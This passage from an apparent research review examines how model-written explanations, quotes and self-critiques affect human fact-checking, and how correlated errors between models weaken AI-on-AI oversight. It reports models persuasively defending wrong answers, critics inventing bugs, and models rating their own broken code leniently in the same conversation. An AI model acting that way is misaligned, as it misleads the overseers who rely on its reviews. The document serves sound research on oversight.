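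As in the Irons experiment, the researchers chose the answers and had a model argue for them, asking GPT-4o why each answer was correct whether or not it was. They then sent the same request to Perplexity, an AI search engine that they had set to run GPT-4o, and randomly picked three of the sources it returned. GPT-4o therefore also helped find the links, using a query that assumed the answer. The researchers still judged the pages to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. Reference pages give much the same population for Brazil whichever answer the searcher expects, but the pages found for a disputed question, such as whether a supplement shortens colds, would depend on the expected answer.

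Three of GPT-4o's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil undermined its answer by giving populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time after reading a contradictory explanation and 83% of the time after reading a consistent one. GPT-4o probably contradicted itself because it had learned the right figures but was arguing for a conclusion it would not have reached on its own. The explanations would not contain such contradictions if the model also had the figures wrong.

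When Theta gave both links and an explanation, people accepted 77% of its wrong answers, almost as many as with no aid, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who had both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation reached the wrong verdict on 57% of the claims that GPT-3.5 had misjudged, compared with 46% for people who had only the paragraphs. The group with both took slightly longer, so they don't seem to have skipped the reading.

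Warren and colleagues found no such harm. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window, which came from an existing dataset and were not chosen by Qwen. One group also read Qwen's explanation of its verdict, another read its explanation of why it was more or less certain, and the third got no explanation. The explanations cited specific passages in the documents and described how each one related to the verdict or the certainty.

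When Qwen's prediction was wrong, people used it 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with neither. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis by one of the experiment's researchers, reports a direct test of these differences. If explanations had no effect, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 31% of the time.

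This result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. Each group judged about 280 wrong predictions, four per person. If the judgments are treated as independent, the four-point rise for explanations of the verdict has a margin of about eight points either way, so the true effect could be a rise of 12 points. The task also made it easy to be cautious. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, but people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then had people choose between using the prediction and doing more research, which let those with doubts hold back without deciding that the AI was wrong.

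Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance. It suggests that explanations replace some reading even when the evidence is one click away. Of the people with no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Sun warns that an explanation built around the evidence could be very persuasive even if it quoted selectively or out of context, and that readers might not notice the misquoting when the documents are long or complex.

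### Quotes without the verdict

Over-reliance could come from the system that makes an aid or from the parts of its output that people see. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of what people see by showing different groups more or less of a single assistant's output. The 1,918 sentences to be checked came from Google's Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people, so it was closely related to the model that wrote the sentences but not the same one. No group had an assistant from another company.

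The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least sure. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the valid runs reached the same verdict. It was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. One group of raters worked without the assistant, and nine other groups saw different combinations of its search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. All the raters could also do their own research online.

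Showing raters only the assistant's searches and quotes gave the best result, raising accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Also showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but lowered overall accuracy to 69.8%. This implies that accuracy was about 45% when the verdict was wrong, well below the unaided raters' 61.5%.

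The quotes did no harm even though the assistant had not chosen them impartially. For each sentence, the researchers took the output with the highest quality score among the runs that agreed with the assistant's most common verdict, so even raters who saw only quotes saw evidence from a run that had reached that verdict. It may have helped that the researchers had trained the assistant to look for evidence both for and against each claim, that a program had checked that every quote was verbatim, and that raters could see the full list of searches and run their own. An assistant that searched with its conclusion in mind might well produce more misleading quotes.

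The choice of sentences also matters because the finding that quotes don't hurt when the assistant is wrong comes from cases where it was close to undecided. The assistant was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280. On the other errors, its runs mostly agreed on the same wrong verdict. Rerunning the assistant would not reveal these errors, and they are the ones it seems most likely to support with consistent quotes.

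One of the ten groups saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly below the unaided group and significantly below the group with searches and quotes. The display neither misled them when the assistant was wrong nor helped them when the assistant was right, so they may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

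The benefit of quotes did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%, and searches and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The researchers think the raters improved with practice, since many had done similar work by then. An aid that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to the same people a few months later. In a separate test that offered a bonus for accuracy, quotes also gave no significant benefit, and people still relied too much on the full output.

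Raters also took longer with every display than when they worked alone, perhaps because they read the assistant's output in addition to doing their own research. In the experiments by Irons and Si, by contrast, the aids saved time.

### Form and source

These experiments give fairly good evidence that the form of an aid matters. Jain and colleagues varied only how much of the same assistant's output people saw, and those who saw both its verdict and its reasoning were much worse at catching its mistakes. Si and colleagues gave the retrieval and explanation groups the same ten paragraphs, so the explanations were not based on a worse search. Irons and colleagues point to older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information but notice fewer errors when it also recommends a decision. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*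 (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers improved when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show that gap.

There is much less evidence about the effect of an aid's source, because in most of these studies the form changed along with the source. When a model's explanation did worse than a retriever's passages, the explanation was also shorter, argued for a conclusion and usually gave a verdict. The same kind of text might have misled people just as much if a person or a rival model had written it. Jain and colleagues' results with quotes suggest that a model can produce useful aids for checking a related model, but their study had no quotes from an unrelated model for comparison.

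The studies also differed in where their wrong answers came from. Irons and Kim had a model defend errors that the researchers had asked for. Warren used real mistakes by Qwen, which Qwen also explained, but the evidence came from another source and nobody else wrote competing explanations. In Si's experiment, GPT-3.5 made and explained mistakes about claims that people had written. None of these studies compared a model's explanation of its own mistake with another author's explanation of the same mistake.

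*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared explanations of similar form written by experts and by a language model. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with an AI's prediction alone or with one of these explanations as well. On this task, the model's explanations helped people both accept correct predictions and recover from wrong ones. With them, participants agreed with 89.2% of the correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 68.3% and 36.2% with the experts' explanations and 62.5% and 27.5% with the prediction alone.

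That result counts against a simple rule that people's explanations are safer than a model's, but it doesn't settle whether the source matters, because participants also rated the model's explanations as the clearest. LSAT questions may also suit explanations unusually well, because the whole argument is on the page and a reader can test each step without looking anything up, which isn't possible for a question such as whether a supplement shortens colds. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving the score requires suitable outside information.

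To measure the effect of source, researchers could collect questions that a model gets wrong without being prompted to. The model, a different company's model and a person could then each write an explanation of the same length, using the same documents and instructions. Other groups of participants could see quotes chosen by each of the three instead. Telling only half the participants who made the aid would separate the effect of its content from the effect of a label such as "a different AI".

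## Shared errors between the answer and the aid

In the example of the 100 supplements, an aid was accurate on average but often failed on the questions the assistant got wrong. Mistakes that occur together more often than they would if they were independent are called *correlated errors*.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. The judge can't tell which are right, but has an aid that endorses or rejects each one. An aid made by the assistant itself endorses 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A weaker aid from an independent source endorses 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

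| | Self-produced aid | Separate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers endorsed | 720 of 800 | 600 of 800 |
| Wrong answers endorsed | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Correct verdicts | 720 + 40 = 760 (76%) | 600 + 120 = 720 (72%) |
| Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125 | 0.75 / 0.40 = 1.875 |
| Endorsed answers that are right | 720 / 880 = 82% | 600 / 680 = 88% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 40 / 120 = 33% | 120 / 320 = 38% |

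Before the judge consults an aid, an answer has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If an aid made by the same model supports the answer, the odds rise to 4 × 1.125 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If an aid from an independent source supports it, they rise to 4 × 1.875 = 7.5 to 1, or 88%.

The self-produced aid has more correct verdicts only because most answers are right and it rarely rejects an answer. An aid that endorsed all 1,000 answers would be even more accurate, at 80%, but wouldn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. If fewer than about 73% of the answers were right, the separate aid would also have the higher overall accuracy.

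The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the judge accepts every endorsed answer and discards every rejected one, and that accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as discarding a right one. The total harm is 160c + 80 with the self-produced aid, 80c + 200 with the separate aid, and 200c if the judge ignores both and accepts everything. The separate aid does less harm than the self-produced one when c is above 1.5, but accepting everything does the least harm when c is below about 1.67. The self-produced aid is therefore never the best choice.

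An aid can reject most of the mistakes it would not make itself and still endorse 80% of wrong answers. Suppose a model rejects nine in ten of those mistakes and endorses all the mistakes it would make. If it shares 78% of the assistant's mistakes, it endorses 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 80% of the wrong answers. The medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested repeated their own mistakes, or something compatible with them, at about that rate. When asked in a new conversation to check their own wrong answers, they accepted 71% on average. A checker that accepted 71% of wrong answers and every right one would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.71, or 1.4.

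An aid can also have a low ratio because it is lenient. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from US court opinions and changed some of the page numbers to point to a different page of the same case. Models read the cited page and judged whether it supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95.9% of the genuine citations and 63.5% of the altered ones, a ratio of 1.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 89.0% and 43.7%, a ratio of 2.0. If 80% of citations were genuine, Opus would judge slightly more citations correctly (84.0% against 82.5%), but only 85.8% of the citations it accepted would be genuine, compared with 89.1% for Gemini.

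Neither model had chosen the citations, so the gap is not evidence of shared errors. Verma also replaced some citations with ones from an unrelated case. Both models caught more than 99% of those, which puts their ratios above 100. An aid that catches almost every mistake of one kind can therefore be nearly useless for another.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option. Among 71 models on a leaderboard with four options per question, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

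These rates matter to a judge who treats a second model's agreement as an endorsement. Suppose the second model agrees with 90% of the first model's right answers and is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second model agrees with 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the first's wrong answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If its wrong choices were random, it would agree with about 17%, which gives a ratio of 5.4.

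The researchers then tested which pairs of models most often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to this rate on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger one, and having the same architecture added 7.6 on the larger one. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also had a higher rate than two models of average accuracy, by 13.5 points on the smaller leaderboard and 5.0 on the larger one. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

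Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity score that also uses the probability each model gives to every option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option an average probability of p and q, and each question has m options, it equals

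p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (m − 1)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.31. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

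Newer models share errors too. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

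equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. It describes how much the judges' agreement reduces statistical uncertainty, but doesn't predict the accuracy of their majority vote.

Taking the aid from another company seems to help little compared with using a different model from the same company. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models and found correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on an easier mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate numerical quantities and found that errors were much more correlated when the same model made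 both attempts. The correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 when different models made them. By the formula above, 30 attempts by one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 by different models to about 1.65.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group is wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and each model is the only one wrong on a separate quarter. In the second case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and each pair is wrong on a separate quarter while the third model is right. Any two models' errors are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three are wrong together on 25% of questions in the first case and on none in the second.

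Chen found a milder version of this problem with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than the roughly 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A judge who consulted all 67 models on one of those 17 problems would find no right answer.

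A developer looking for a less similar model might compare how the candidates write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and compressed them in pairs, because two texts that follow the same patterns shrink more when compressed together. They removed the effect of how often each model used each character, then checked how often the same models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead gave nearly equal averages (0.141 and 0.139). The relationship between similar writing and shared errors is modest, and even the pairs with the least similar writing shared more errors than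 chance would produce.

One high correlation, from a forecasting study, needs more caution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Because both errors include the same outcome, they can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, and two people independently named random probabilities around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

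Better evidence of a shared bias in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. Someone who asked all three would have tended to see the second and third models confirm the first one's overestimate. These are older models, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Since a fresh copy of a model can expose only the mistakes that vary between attempts, it matters how much they vary. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often repeated attempts led to the same wrong answer. Each model tried every problem eight times. If n of its attempts were wrong, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers giving each particular wrong answer, the chance that two wrong attempts match is

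[n₁ × (n₁ − 1) + n₂ × (n₂ − 1) + …] / [n × (n − 1)]

For example, if five of six wrong attempts give one answer and the sixth gives another, the result is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.67.

Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning stage on and off. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the rate of matching among the smaller model's wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The pattern also held when counting only problems that the model got wrong in both modes.

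Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which most attempts were wrong fell from about 37% to 14%. A judge who asks a reasoning model twice will see fewer wrong answers, but when the first answer is wrong, the second is more likely to match it.

Some software treats disagreement between repeated attempts as a warning sign. Althoubi cites a test of this method by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers per question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a disagreement detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts and 0.46 on errors that appeared in all fifteen.

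More consistent models may even be more prone to certain mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models apply a concept in the same way when they generate examples and when they evaluate them. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more prone to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores.

A case in the study by Bui and Mai is close to the invented one. A model analysed records of electricity demand in Singapore. It chose a calculation, ran it in a computational notebook and quoted a figure in a report. Checking the report against the notebook would miss many of the errors, because the calculation itself was often wrong. The two figures matched in 43 of 48 reports, but only eight of those 43 were right. The other five reports were also wrong.

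The figures therefore matched in all eight right reports and in 35 of the 40 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a match is 1 / 0.875, or 1.14, about the same as for the self-produced aid in the invented case. A match raised the chance that the report was right from 17% to 19%. The comparison could catch a figure that the model had miscopied, but not a calculation that answered the wrong question.

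### What a second model adds

Song tested whether a reviewer from another company finds errors that the original model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then put five errors into each in separate sessions. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models, and Opus in a new session. A program compared the problems they reported with the list of planted errors.

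One review by Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The two reviews found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85 different errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus together found 64 (42.7%). Using the second company's model clearly helped in this comparison, but the Opus and GPT-5.4 reviews were far from independent. If they had been independent, they would have had only about 24 errors in common (56 × 64 / 150).

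The advantage may come from the reviewer's skill as much as from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces for which Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was also the strongest of the outside reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

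Song describes several weaknesses in the data. No raw output survives for the Opus reviews. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the record files, and treats the other Opus records as unverified. The main comparison used the best of three fresh-session Opus runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. In other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and the Opus pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, which suggests that the direction of the result doesn't depend on a single run. However, the matching program may have favoured the mixed pairs, because it compared keywords with Korean text and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main run were in English.

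The experiment is also a limited test of shared mistakes because Opus planted the errors deliberately. Opus might have more trouble finding errors it made unintentionally, in which case the experiment understates the value of an outside reviewer.

A second model helps a judge only if the judge can tell which model to believe when they disagree. Chen calculated that picking a right answer whenever any of 15 models had one would raise accuracy on the easier mix of questions from 92.3%, the best single model's score, to 96.7%. Chen then tried several programs that predict which model to trust for each question, but they achieved almost none of that gain. Disagreement is a reason for the judge to look more closely, but the judge still has to work out which answer is right.

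### Skill against independence

The strongest available model may be the best checker even if it also wrote the answer, because a weaker model can miss mistakes in work it doesn't understand. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written solutions to advanced mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors least often in its own solutions, which seems to support using a different model. But GPT-5 also found errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may just have been harder to spot.

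A model can also check its answer with information it didn't have when it answered. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model may catch its own mistakes. It can focus on one claim, compare conflicting attempts, look up a source or redo a calculation, and follow a checklist based on earlier failures. When the check uses outside evidence, the aid depends less on the model's initial assumptions.

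Verma's experiment shows how much the method of checking can matter. A revised prompt told the models to confirm that any quoted words were on the cited page and that the page supported the specific claim. With this prompt, Opus accepted 94.9% of the genuine citations and 48.5% of those with a wrong page number. Its likelihood ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.0, equal to Gemini's with the original prompt. Gemini's rose to 2.7.

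In the invented case, the self-produced aid would match the separate one if it endorsed 90% of the right answers and only 48% of the wrong ones, since 0.90 / 0.48 = 1.875. A stronger model that could do this would be the better aid, regardless of which model wrote the answer. It is unclear whether checking can make a model endorse so few wrong answers.

Simply asking a model to judge its own answer doesn't seem to do it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured checkers in terms close to those of the invented case. They imagined a system that generates answers until the checker accepts one, and defined the checker's gain as

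gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the invented case, the aid made by the same model would have a gain of 1.8 points, and the separate aid would have a gain of 8.2. Across 37 models and nine kinds of task, gains were generally largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

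One reason may be that newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models' answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. If a mistake survives this checking, the model has already missed it, so another check by the same model helps less. Lu and colleagues did not give the checkers tools or sources, so their results are of little use for judging checks that bring in new evidence.

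Adding weak but different judges can help or hurt. Hossain and colleagues added five older open models, which were right 66% of the time on average, to six leading ones. The two groups' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and adding the older models raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so the gain in independence did not make up for the loss of skill.

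On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where those three models averaged only 71%, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three together scored 68.0%. Each difference is ten pairs or fewer, which is too small to be conclusive, but both fit the idea that independence is worth more when the strongest models are often wrong on the same items.

Whether the same model or an independent source makes the better aid probably depends on the kind of mistake. A strong model is likely to be good at catching its own slips, such as bugs or arithmetic errors, when it can run the code or redo the sum. Song's results fit this, since Opus scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at reviewing the code, though much lower on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences were due to chance. When the model has learned something false, as with the assistant that believes in the cold supplement, it checks its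 answer against the same false belief. A weaker source is then more useful if it can find the trials and read them correctly.

Because a model's own test score is a poor guide to how well it reviews, Bui and Mai compared two ways of choosing a reviewer for each of four models' answers. The first chose the model that had scored best when answering alone. The second audited the reviewing itself and chose whichever option had produced the best final answers, including using no reviewer. On new questions, 79.7% of final answers were correct with the second method and 76.8% with the first. For GPT-5.4-mini's answers, the reviewer chosen by the first method lowered accuracy by 4.8 points compared with no review. In a separate test with a small model checking numerical reports, the two methods did equally well.

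A judge with both aids has less need to choose between them. If both support an answer in the invented case, and their remaining mistakes are unrelated, the likelihood ratio is 1.125 × 1.875, or about 2.1, and the chance that the answer is right rises to 89%. That is only about one point higher than with the separate aid alone.

A small study is enough to show how an aid behaves on wrong answers. A developer who collected 50 of the assistant's wrong answers would expect the self-produced aid to endorse about 40 and the separate aid about 20, and chance would seldom move either count by more than seven. Collecting the 50 answers is harder, because someone has to discover that they are wrong without relying on the assistant or on a model that shares its mistakes.

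## Models that criticise or argue against their own answers

A developer with no independent source can still get a different kind of aid by asking the answering model for a *self-critique*, an account of the flaws in its own answer. In the cold-supplement example, a good self-critique would include the seven other trials that found no benefit. But a model can't include trials it never came across, and a model told to find fault may invent a flaw in a correct answer.

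### Why checking might be easier than answering

The case for self-critique is that pointing out a mistake can take much less work than avoiding it. One task Saunders and colleagues used is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It lists many conditions, each of which can be met in three ways, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The solver has to choose true or false for every letter so that all the conditions hold, which can take a long search. To show that a proposed solution fails, a critic only has to name one broken condition, which the judge can check by looking up three values.

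For the same reason, a model can make a mistake in an answer and still be able to spot it afterwards. Someone who can't solve a puzzle can often see at once that a particular solution is wrong.

Finding no flaw in an answer is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a critic exposes 60% of wrong answers, and the judge never accepts a false criticism. All the right answers survive and so do 40% of the wrong ones, so a right answer is 2.5 times as likely to survive as a wrong one (1 / 0.4). If the critic shares the answering model's false beliefs on half of the wrong answers, it exposes none of those and 60% of the rest, or 30% overall. The ratio then falls to about 1.4 (1 / 0.7).

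Critiques can also be hard to judge. Saunders and colleagues point out that a criticism of an answer about how to solve climate change may raise economic questions as hard as the original one. They also warn that a misleading criticism of a good answer can look just like a sound criticism of a bad one. Their raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques of a summary, no more often than when comparing two summaries, which suggests that the critiques were no easier to judge than the summaries.

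### What raters found with a model's self-critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI language models on examples written by people to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. The same model did both jobs, so the critic had no knowledge that the summariser lacked. Raters then wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could copy and edit.

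Raters who were given the critiques wrote about 50% more criticisms than raters working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average score of 4.9 out of 7, while raters working alone found fault with 54% and gave an average of 5.6. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and many were about things the summary had left out.

Raters may have made more criticisms with the critiques only because they accepted bad ones. To test this, the researchers had people hide a flaw in each summary they wrote and record what it was. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the critiques don't seem to have made raters much more likely to accept bad criticisms.

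The hidden flaws were mistakes that people had made on purpose. For the model's own summaries, nobody had a list of the true flaws, so the experiment can't show what share of its own mistakes the model exposed. The experiment also didn't include critiques from a different model, so it didn't test whether an outside critic would be more useful.

Stronger models' work was harder to criticise. More than 30% of the summaries from the strongest of five models had no flaw that raters could find, compared with less than 15% from the weakest. Even among summaries with a known flaw, critiques of a stronger model's work were less often helpful, presumably because its remaining flaws were subtler. Yet when each model criticised its own work, the stronger models did better, so their skill at criticism had grown faster than the difficulty of finding flaws in their work. This trend was less clear on the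 logic and arithmetic tasks, and the researchers did not know whether it would hold if the summariser and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model can sometimes tell that an answer is bad without saying what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the scores lead to better answers than the critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that it doesn't explain.

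On summaries, the scores led to better answers than the critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. The scores also led to better answers on 3-SAT, but the critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. One advantage of critiques is that people can reject bad ones, so a model can in effect try out a doubtful criticism on them.

A gap in favour of the scores doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding something. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries were often flawed, and mark the summary down without having found a flaw. A judge could treat an unexplained poor score as a reason to look harder, but it gives the judge nothing to check.

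### Trained critics and invented bugs

Training can make a model a better critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find bugs in Python code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI had built both from the same starting model, so they were closely related but not identical. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that ranked highly.

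The programmers could judge critiques well enough for training mainly when they already knew of a bug in the code. They agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to compare it with, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, programmers preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the reviewers' short critiques, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

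CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented or trivial one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest total:

total = predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

The predicted rating comes from a model trained on the programmers' rankings. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The researchers could choose any point along this trade-off, but they did not know which would help raters most because testing each one would have required a separate round of training.

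Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the model's own critiques. The model could not match this balance at any setting. The reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered its output. They could run the code to see whether a reported bug was real, but a reader has no equally quick way to check a claim that a supplement trial was badly designed.

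The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other raters re-rated flawless answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating to 6%. People saw critiques only for answers where the critic had reported a problem, which would raise the 24% figure. Some may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken criticism, so a critic can lead people to reject good answers as well as help them avoid relying on bad ones.

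### Leniency towards an answer in the same conversation

How strictly a model judges its answer can depend on where the answer appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code to fix reported problems in software projects and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely the code was to be correct. The projects' tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

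| Where the model rated its own code | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the turn after writing it | 0.92 |
| In the same response | 0.89 |

The model rated a broken fix above a working one in about 1% of pairs in a new conversation, compared with about 11% in the same response. When GPT-5 rated its own code, its ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. Pasting the code into a new conversation is therefore an easy way to get a stricter review.

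The 0.99 result also supports self-produced aids, since a model that had just written broken code could recognise it as broken. The medical-image models that Jin and colleagues tested could not recognise their own mistakes, most of which persisted in a new conversation. A faulty fix may contradict something visible in the code, whereas a model that misreads an image usually misreads it the same way again.

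### Whether models prefer their own work

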